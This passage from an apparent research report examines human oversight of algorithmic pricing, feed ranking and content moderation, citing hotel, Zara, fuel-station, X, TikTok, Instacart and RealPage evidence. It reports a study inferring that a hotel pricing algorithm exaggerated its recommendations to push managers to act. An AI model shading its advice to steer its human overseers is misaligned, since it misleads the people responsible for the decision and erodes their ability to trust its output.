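Züger and colleagues also asked why employees depart from a system's recommendation. A bonus for lending volume encourages risk, and one for accurate forecasts encourages caution. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may follow the system to protect themselves. Some employees overestimated the system's abilities, which makes it harder to know when to challenge it. The study cannot show how much each factor matters, but the Chinese records support its point about incentives.

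### Hotel managers who seldom change a price

Pricing records show that the person in charge often does nothing. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed almost six million daily room prices and about 60,000 bookings from nine hotels over roughly 14 months. The hotels had about 50 rooms each and were mostly in resorts. An outside company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, and the hotel's manager decided whether to use it.

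The algorithm changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. When they did, they usually copied the recommendation exactly. Copying took one click, whereas entering a different price meant opening another screen. In the cases the researchers analysed most closely, managers copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if it had moved by more than 10%.

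This looks like automation bias, but Garcia and colleagues explain it by the cost of a manager's time. In their model, the loss from a wrong price is

loss = η(p − p*)²,

where p is the current price, p* is the best price and η measures how sensitive profit is to mistakes. Doubling the gap makes the loss four times as large. A busy manager therefore ignores small gaps and looks only when the recommended change is big enough to justify the effort. She can then copy the advice, or spend more time working out a price herself.

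The company that designed the algorithm would like the manager to change prices more often. It charges the hotel a fixed fee, but it advertises its clients' revenue gains and bears none of the manager's effort. It can encourage her to act by exaggerating its recommendations. Suppose a room costs €100 and the algorithm's data suggest €110. Recommending €112 makes a price change look more urgent. If the manager copies the recommendation, the price is €2 too high, which does far less damage than leaving it €10 too low.

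The researchers estimate that the algorithm exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2. When managers set their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as one would expect if they had learned to discount the advice. The researchers had no access to the algorithm's code, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behaviour, using a model in which managers judge its size correctly. The estimate could be too high if managers instead gave the advice too little weight.

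Garcia and colleagues then used the model to compare arrangements by how much each reduced the loss from wrong prices, relative to never changing a price. The current arrangement reduced this loss by only 1% to 2%. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced it by between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel. These percentages are shares of the mispricing loss, not of revenue.

About 80% of the gain from full automation would come from changing prices more often. Another 10% would come from removing the exaggeration, since an algorithm that sets prices itself doesn't need to persuade managers. According to the estimates, the managers had access to better information than the algorithm, but using it took so much effort that most of it did not affect prices.

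A hotel might get much of this benefit while keeping some human review. Some pricing companies let their software make changes within an agreed range and ask a person to approve anything outside it. None of the nine hotels tested this, and the estimates for full automation come from simulations, which do not show how guests would react to prices that changed every week.

### Old habits and a new number at Zara

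The fashion retailer Zara holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the markdowns with help from a small committee. The process was informal until 2007. Zara then worked with researchers on software that forecast demand and recommended prices. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast fashion retailer* (2012) reports that the software raised clearance revenue by about 6% in a controlled trial in all Belgian and Irish stores during the 2008 autumn and winter season.

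The company introduced the software more widely in 2010 and let managers override it, but they overrode it too often to get its full benefit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used records from seven clearance campaigns to find out why. The managers had no financial reason to deviate. They were still following their old method of watching how fast stock was running out and merging price categories so that they had fewer prices to set.

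This habit shows up in the overrides. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week needed to sell the remaining stock increased the probability of an override by 2.3% and the size of the change by 10.8%. Each additional price to set increased the probability by 6.8% and the size by 22.6%. But managers of franchised stores showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

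Fixed rules limited all of these decisions. During a sale, a price could never rise. Products that had cost the same during the season had to share a sale price, and a group that had been cheaper than another could not become more expensive than it. If basic tops had cost €19.95 and €14.95, a manager could eventually sell both at €9.95, but could not sell the first for €7.95 and the second for €9.95. These rules kept the price list consistent, but managers could still choose a markdown that was not the most profitable.

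Zara changed the software's display to encourage managers to follow its recommendations. It first showed them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a value was good or bad. With both changes in place, adherence among franchise managers rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Managers of Zara's own stores had already begun to take the measure into account, and their adherence rose only slightly, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study.

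Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that overall revenue also rose. Some overrides are profitable, as at Zalando, so adherence alone is a poor goal. Zara's managers seem to have dropped some of their worse overrides after learning how to read a number, and they kept their authority over prices.

### German fuel stations and their rivals

Garcia and colleagues avoided the problem of competing algorithms by choosing hotels that were not next to another client of the same pricing company. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied that problem at German fuel stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations there must report price changes to a public authority, so the researchers could follow prices closely and subtract wholesale costs to estimate margins.

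Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public list of customers existed, so the researchers looked for stations whose behaviour had suddenly changed in ways that suggested automation: more price changes per day, smaller changes, and faster reactions to competitors. They classified a station as a likely adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time.

Margins rose after likely adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. The average increase was about 9%, according to a 2020 working paper. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. In the 2024 version, margins in markets with two or three stations also rose only if all of them adopted. If a station earned 8 cents per litre, a 28% increase would add about 90 cents to the price of a 40-litre tank.

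This dependence on rivals is the strongest reason to suspect weaker competition, because software that only forecast demand better or saved labour should also help a station that has no competitor, or one whose competitor still sets prices by hand. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which would also fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, as in the simulations described earlier.

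The main doubt concerns the inferred adoption dates. A station might change prices more often because it has a new manager or because its brand has changed its strategy. Stations also choose when to adopt, perhaps when they expect higher margins anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from what the rest of its brand was doing. This removes the influence of purely local reasons for adopting, but if a brand bought software and switched to a less aggressive pricing policy in the same month, they would still attribute the policy's effect to the software.

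The records also do not show how much control people at the stations had over prices. Some may have had a veto, like the participants in Normann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, or price limits that they rarely used. The study shows that margins rose in a real market after stations had probably adopted pricing software, but not whether any form of human oversight would have kept them down.

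### What people do when they are busy

Better information explains only some of the overrides in these firms. The Chinese officers and German bankers could ask people about their finances and learn things that were not in the software's data. Hotel managers also had useful knowledge but seldom took the time to apply it. At Zara, the overrides followed inventory, which the software already had data on.

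Incentives mattered most where an employee gained from a decision that cost the firm money, such as when a loan officer needed more approvals to keep up with colleagues. They explain much less at Zara, where managers were trying to raise revenue and the software was designed to do the same. A new bonus scheme would probably not have helped managers who already believed they were raising revenue.

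Workload had no consistent effect on how often people followed the software. When busy, hotel managers left the old price in place, Zara's own managers went back to their old method, and franchise managers tended to follow the recommendation. In each case, they seem to have done what was easiest.

A firm can partly choose which option is easiest for its staff. An overworked hotel manager leaves a price alone if the software needs her click to change it, but lets a new price through if the software applies it unless she objects. The hotel's log would show few overrides under either design, even though the algorithm would decide almost nothing under the first and almost everything under the second.

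## Evidence on limits and human control in content feeds

A hotel manager can at least click to accept each new room price, but a feed involves too many rankings for staff to approve each one. They can only set the ranking rules, check samples of the results and answer complaints.

There is also no agreed right answer for what a feed should show. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, and a shop can count its profit. But when a user watches a video, the platform may record a success while she may regret watching it. Her parents, an advertiser and a regulator might each have preferred a different video. The review formula needs an error rate, which nobody can calculate for a feed without first deciding what the correct ranking would have been.

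Mistakes are easier to define when a platform enforces a written rule than when it ranks posts. Two reviewers can check a removed post against the hate speech policy, although they may still disagree about a joke. For this reason, figures on human review mostly concern removed posts and suspended accounts, while research on ranking mostly measures its effects on users.

### Two posts and one changed weight

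A ranking score multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight, so changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model predicts that a user is more likely to like a friend's holiday photo but more likely to reply to a stranger's angry post about a council vote. The weights on likes and replies can then determine which post appears first.

| Invented example | Holiday photo | Angry post |
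|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 8% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 2% | 6% |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the angry post's score halved | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The photo ranks first when a reply counts twice as much as a like. The order flips at a reply weight of 3, so if an engineer raises the weight to 5, the angry post ranks first, even though the posts and predictions are the same. Halving the angry post's score, a simple form of demotion, puts the photo back on top.

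Lowering the reply weight also pushes down posts like a friend's request for restaurant tips, since they attract replies too. Demotion affects only posts that a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, has marked as a problem, so it depends on how well the classifier works and who defined the category.

Real weights can differ widely. When Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. The gap is partly because reports are much rarer than likes. With these weights, the photo would score 0.37 and the angry post 0.85. But if the model also predicted a 0.2% chance that the user would report the angry post, its score would fall to about 0.11. The order would then depend on a prediction about a very rare event, and a small error in that prediction could reverse it. X has since published newer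 code, so these figures illustrate the method and don't describe its current feed.

### What the ranking puts on the screen

Effects on exposure are the easiest to establish because researchers can compare two versions of the same person's feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, US users installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from X's algorithmic feed and the first 100 from its chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

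News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic feed, while the share of liberal posts was 32% and 33%, respectively. The average post had about 13,200 likes in the algorithmic feed, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

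These figures come from one platform in one summer. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The tilt therefore needn't reflect a deliberate choice by Musk. It could arise if conservative posts attracted more reactions.

More reactions do not necessarily mean more satisfied users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about the posts in each. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

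Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility declined, but the new order risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. A platform that replaces clicks with stated preferences may therefore face this trade-off, and someone at the company still has to decide which problem matters more.

A news site can compare its software with a human editor more directly, because an editor can choose the stories on a front page. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, by Peukert, Sen and Claussen, describes a field experiment at an online news outlet. On average, readers clicked more on stories a personalised algorithm recommended than on those an editor picked. The editor did relatively better when the site had little data about a reader. The researchers calculated that the best division of work between the two could raise clicks by up to 13%.

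That is similar to the metals retailer's program, which gave each quote to the salesperson or her model, whichever was likely to do better. But clicks were the measure of success. An editor may put a dull story about pension reform on the front page because she thinks readers should know about it, and by this measure her choice would be a mistake.

### Seven weeks on a different feed

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run the largest early experiments on whether feeds change what people think, using Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization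 or political attitudes.

Companion studies at Meta examined posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts. They also found no effect on attitudes, although like-minded content was common and resharing amplified political news. Many readers concluded from these results that feed algorithms have little political influence.

Gauthier and colleagues instead tested whether starting to use an algorithm changes people in ways that switching it off later doesn't undo. They recruited active X users in the United States through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people.

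Among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative on current issues:

- they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- they were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- they were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

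Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could matter across a large electorate. Party loyalty and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties did not change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

As in the Meta study, switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes among the roughly 3,800 people who began on it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. Those who tried the algorithm started to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

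This would explain why the 2020 trials found nothing, but other explanations are possible. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to new content from people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control. The 2020 trials also did not test what happens when someone first starts using Meta's algorithm.

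### Moving hostile posts down the page

Switching off an entire algorithm changes the amount of news, entertainment and politics at once, but a trial on X during the 2024 election campaign changed only one element of the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered the feed as the page loaded, without X's help. They described the trial in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, and *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

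The extension sent political posts to a language model, which checked each one for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the first group and left the others' feeds alone. For half of the second group, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The treatment lasted a week, and in a survey the next day, people rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100.

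| Result in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen, relative to the control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, one day later | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Plausible range for the change in warmth | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

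Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes two points on a 100-point scale sound large, and the ranges extend almost to zero. Oddly, adding 23% had as big an effect as removing 91%. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, removing 91% should have had about four times as large an effect. The samples were too small to tell whether the true effects differ that much.

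Still, the experiment shows that a demotion rule can change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a few days. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates at which people liked and reshared posts, and about 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. However, the researchers could have missed a small loss of activity, which would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

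The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and saw at least some political content. About a quarter of those screened saw too little of it to take part, and the rule might have less effect on people like them.

A platform that adopted it would also have to defend its definition of hostility. People chose the threshold of four features, and lowering it to two would demote many more posts, perhaps including sharp but legitimate criticism of a government. Human oversight would mean checking samples of the classifier's decisions, especially to see whether it demoted one party's ordinary arguments more often than the other's, since the participants' reactions don't measure this.

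### Buttons and switches for users

Platforms often point out that users can correct their own feeds. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed an extension with a button for rejecting unwanted videos. The button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Not interested", for some volunteers and sent nothing for a control group.

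The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations relative to the control group, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Avoiding echo chambers is a reasonable aim for political news, but less so when someone wants to stop seeing videos about dieting.

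Four years later, in November 2026, the European Commission raised a similar problem with TikTok, announcing a preliminary finding that the app's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. Tapping "not interested" may therefore not be enough to change the feed.

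Suppose every dieting video a user watches to the end adds 1 to her estimated interest in the topic, and every tap on "not interested" subtracts 2. If she watches five videos and then taps the button once, her estimated interest is still 3 points higher than before, and she gets more dieting videos. The software counts each video she finishes as interest, even if she watched because it upset her.

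Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (2026) reported that TikTok rejects the finding, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. The Commission has access to internal documents that outsiders lack, but it has not published a test like Mozilla's, so readers can't judge how much the button does.

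Users can also leave the personalised feed, since EU law requires large platforms to offer an alternative. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users do so, according to a Commission official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The figure alone doesn't show whether this is because nearly everyone likes the personalised feed or because few people know about the alternative or can find it.

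On X, 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. The participants were active users from a survey panel, and X showed the two feeds as adjacent tabs, so the share isn't directly comparable, but it does suggest that more people will use an alternative when they can see it. The experiment also suggests that switching may have a limited effect, because a chronological feed still contains the accounts that a user found through the algorithm.

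Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports a preliminary finding against TikTok from February 2026. The Commission judged the app's time limits ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. With both tools, limiting use takes more effort than continuing to scroll.

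### Appeals and the trouble with reversal rates

When platforms restrict a post, they give its author a reason, which also goes into a public EU database. The database can show how many of these restrictions software handles, but the stated reasons don't show whether the decisions were correct. Appeals come closer to showing that, because someone looks at the post again.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers users' disputes with platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, an outside body certified under the Digital Services Act, checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half of them. Most concerned Facebook and Instagram.

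| Type of dispute | Accepted | Decided after seeing the content | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

If a platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, without seeing the content. Including these defaults, users won 88% of the time, but a default decision shows only that the platform did not send the material. The centre also does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

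Even the 59% is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong, because people do not choose at random which decisions to dispute. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b the share of correct decisions that people appeal. If the reviewers make no mistakes, then

reversal rate = ea / [ea + (1 − e)b].

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 5% of the wrong removals and 0.1% of the correct ones, so reviewers receive 1,000 justified appeals and 980 unjustified ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 51% of the appealed removals, although 98% of all removals were right.

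Suppose a second platform gets 10% of its removals wrong. Its users also appeal 5% of the wrong removals, but its appeal button is easier to find, so they appeal 0.5% of the correct ones. The reversal rate is 53%. The second platform makes five times as many mistakes as the first, but their published reversal rates are almost the same.

The centre's caseload is far from a random sample. About half of the decisions it reviewed concerned reported hate speech that platforms had left up, and it overturned 70% of those. User groups helped make March 2026 its busiest month. Organisations that monitor hate speech are likely to pick clear violations, which would raise the reversal rate. The cases are useful for finding weak spots in a platform's enforcement, but they can't show how much hate speech the platform handles correctly.

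A platform could estimate its error rate by having two people independently recheck a random sample of removals, for example 1,000, and a second sample of posts it left up. The rate at which the reviewers disagreed would also show how much of the apparent error comes from vague rules. This method resembles a lender's random sample of refused applicants, but it costs much less because nobody has to lend money.

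Demotion is almost absent from the centre's figures, because it began to accept disputes about demoted content only in March 2026.

Time is another limit, since the centre took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which they had blurred the parts Meta's rules prohibit. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. After three months, a post about next Sunday's election would no longer find viewers, though a photograph still might.

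### An appeal form with room for a reason

Reviewers can do little if an appeal contains nothing new. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that users appealing decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, which would leave reviewers with roughly the same information as the first moderator or program.

Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It will also let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and remove prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made these commitments binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

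Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reported that Meta avoided a fine and agreed to change the two platforms. The company said that it agreed after constructive discussions and that the changes would give users more detailed ways to appeal.

The new form should make good appeals easier to recognise. It could raise the reversal rate by giving reviewers better evidence, or lower it by making the process simpler and so attracting more weak appeals. A fall in the rate next year therefore won't by itself mean that Meta's first decisions have improved or that its reviewers have become stricter.

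### The cases on feed design

The Commission has moved more slowly on the design of feeds than on complaint forms. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could encourage compulsive use. It suggested that TikTok disable the endless scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendation system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

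In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026) reported that a fine could run into billions of euros. Meta disputes the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. In September a Commission spokesperson said that neither company had offered anything satisfactory enough to close the cases, Eunews (2026) reported.

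The November 2026 finding intervenes most directly in the ranking. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. In the earlier example, dropping viewing time would mean setting one weight to zero. That would be an unusually direct limit on a feed, since the Digital Services Act otherwise mostly requires platforms to explain their ranking and offer an alternative.

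If TikTok dropped viewing time, likes and comments would count for more, and the experiments on X give some reason to worry about ranking by active reactions. The software would also have little information about the preferences of people who never tap a button. TikTok could compare versions of the feed on random groups of users before changing it for everyone, and the Commission could ask to see the results.

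None of these design cases had produced a final decision by the end of November 2026. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. That case concerned paid verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it didn't settle what the law requires of a ranking algorithm.

### From a few days of anger to lasting harm

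The cases against TikTok and Meta rest on a stronger claim than the experiments can support. The Commission says that repeated exposure to videos about sadness or body image can deepen anxiety and worsen existing eating disorders. But to find a breach, it only has to show that TikTok failed to assess such risks adequately or take effective measures against them. It doesn't have to measure how many users the feed made ill, so even a final decision against TikTok would leave the size of the harm unknown.

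According to mitk.am, an official told reporters that investigators focused on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence on mental health was strongest. The public summaries describe how a feed can repeatedly show users content about a painful subject, which is evidence about exposure. They don't compare these users with similar users who saw a more varied feed.

The trials on X found little sign of lasting emotional effects, but neither was designed to study vulnerable users. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but a survey after the experiment no longer detected a difference. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction after seven weeks. Both studies recruited adults, whose average age was about 50 in Gauthier and colleagues' study, so they provide almost no evidence about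 vulnerable teenagers, such as a 15-year-old with an eating disorder.

Effects on political behaviour may last longer, because people kept following the accounts they had found through X's algorithm, but the researchers did not check a year later whether opinions had shifted back. Leaving Facebook entirely has had political effects in experiments, including a fall in polarization in 2018, but those experiments removed friends, groups and news along with the ranking.

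Lawsuits don't supply the missing evidence either. TechCentral.ie reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had deliberately designed addictive features for children and concealed research on the harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a long trial would be expensive, and the payment doesn't show which feature harmed whom.

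To test the claim about rabbit holes, TikTok would have to take adults who often watch videos about dieting or depression, assign some of them to a feed that ignores viewing time, and follow their health for months. Including minors would require stricter safeguards and parental consent. TikTok already has the software to vary the feed, while an outside researcher with a browser extension can't change what people see in the phone app.

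## Outside tests, investigations and case reports

Outsiders can test shop prices more easily than feeds, because anyone can fill an online grocery basket and read the total. If many people do this at the same time, they can find price differences that no single shopper would notice. Loans and rents are harder to check, because investigators need legal powers or the company's agreement to see the important records it holds.

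### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Instacart is a US platform where people order groceries from chains such as Safeway and Costco. In September 2025 a think tank, a consumer organisation and a group of journalists tested whether it showed everyone the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the five tests. Volunteers joined four of them by video call and the fifth in a conference room. In each test, they added the same 18 to 20 items from one store to their baskets and sent in screenshots without buying anything. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, the researchers analysed the 193 whose files were complete and correct.

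At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Overall, 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, on average, the highest price was 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

Instacart bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and offered its software to retailers for experiments. According to Instacart's marketing, each shopper would see small price changes on only a few products, which put a partial limit on the experiments. Shoppers could not object because nobody told them they were in an experiment.

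Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said only ten retailers ran such tests and that retailers controlled their own prices. Target contradicted the last point, saying it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its costs, and had been testing how large this charge should be.

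### Why different prices do not prove profiling

Suppose a platform gives each account a random number and charges $4.89 for crackers if the number is odd and $3.99 if it is even. Two neighbours may see different prices even though the software used no information about either of them. A program that charged more to people with higher incomes could produce the same two prices. To tell which kind of program is in use, researchers have to find out whether certain kinds of people tend to get the higher price.

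Groundwork Collaborative and its partners checked whether prices varied by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful, which fits Instacart's account. But 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out a modest link, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests. They also could not check every kind of data a seller might use, such as a customer's distance from a competing store, which Instacart advertised as a way for retailers to target offers.

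A stronger test would use many pairs of accounts that differ in only one trait, such as a history of buying expensive brands. If the platform assigns prices at random, average prices should be about the same for accounts with and without that trait.

The researchers estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The estimate compares a family that always gets the expensive basket with one that always gets the cheap basket. If Instacart assigned people to new groups for each test, much of the difference would cancel out over a year. The test also can't show whether the experiments raised prices overall. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of participants saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers. If that was the normal price, the experiment gave the others a discount.

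Some of the differences did not affect what people paid. Everyone at one store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Some shoppers therefore thought they were getting a better deal than others, and a check of final prices alone would have missed the difference.

On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings appeared, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. It said families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers had used the tests to learn what customers would pay, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

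Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* explains that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts, so two families may still pay different amounts. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts. The evidence for profiling is therefore weaker for the tests that Instacart stopped than for some of the discounts that continue.

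Consumer Reports also describes two official responses. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation, though the agency would not confirm this. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and criticised the company for burying the notice that state law requires when a firm uses personal data to set prices.

### RealPage and the landlord's right to say no

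Instacart's tests set different prices for customers of the same shop. The case against RealPage, a Texas software company, concerns rents at buildings that should compete with each other. RealPage's software recommends a rent for each available apartment every day. ProPublica drew public attention to the company with an investigation in October 2022. According to ProPublica, the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, and prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise rents.

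The software drew on confidential data that landlords shared with RealPage. Suppose a landlord has 20 empty apartments at $2,000 a month and is thinking of cutting the rent to $1,900. If a competitor's private records show that its building across the street is full at $2,000, the software can recommend that he wait. He still makes his own decision, but with information that competitors normally keep from each other. The simulated pricing programs described earlier had no such common source of recommendations and kept prices high by reacting to each other's past prices.

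RealPage's defence relied partly on human review. Landlords don't have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025) and can reject any rent that seems too high. This is a weak protection for tenants, because the person who reviews the rent earns more when it is higher. The hotel managers studied by Garcia and colleagues also had the final say, and they mostly copied a recommendation or kept the old price. RealPage's software also had an "auto-accept" feature that did not require a click for each price.

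In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement, which still needed a judge's approval. It covers both the software's data and the way landlords respond to its advice:

- The software may no longer use competitors' current non-public data when it recommends a rent. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that RealPage may still use older data to train its models.
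- The training data must be at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. It may not include active leases, and models may not cover an area smaller than a state, Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) adds. For some models, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a stricter limit that allows only nationwide data.
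- RealPage may not design the software to discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation. Hogan Lovells lists auto-accept among the prohibited features, while CRE Daily reports that landlords may still use it if they turn it on themselves.
- A court-appointed monitor will check compliance, for three years according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025). RealPage must also help the U.S. Department of Justice in its lawsuit against property managers that used the software.

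RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the settlement. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee were still pending when the company settled.

The limits on data probably matter more than the change to auto-accept. A busy manager can approve 200 recommended rents one click at a time and never consider a lower one. But without current data from competitors, she can't learn from the software that the building across the street is full. Models trained on older data might still learn that landlords in a region seldom undercut each other, and only a comparison of rents before and after the change could show whether that affects rents.

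Fenwick also expects enforcers to look closely at guardrails and price floors. If many competing landlords use the same software, and it blocks large rent cuts but allows large increases, these limits could keep rents high across a neighbourhood.

### What Massachusetts found in Earnest's files

Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, had written rules on when staff could override its models. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that staff did not follow them. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and the terms. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

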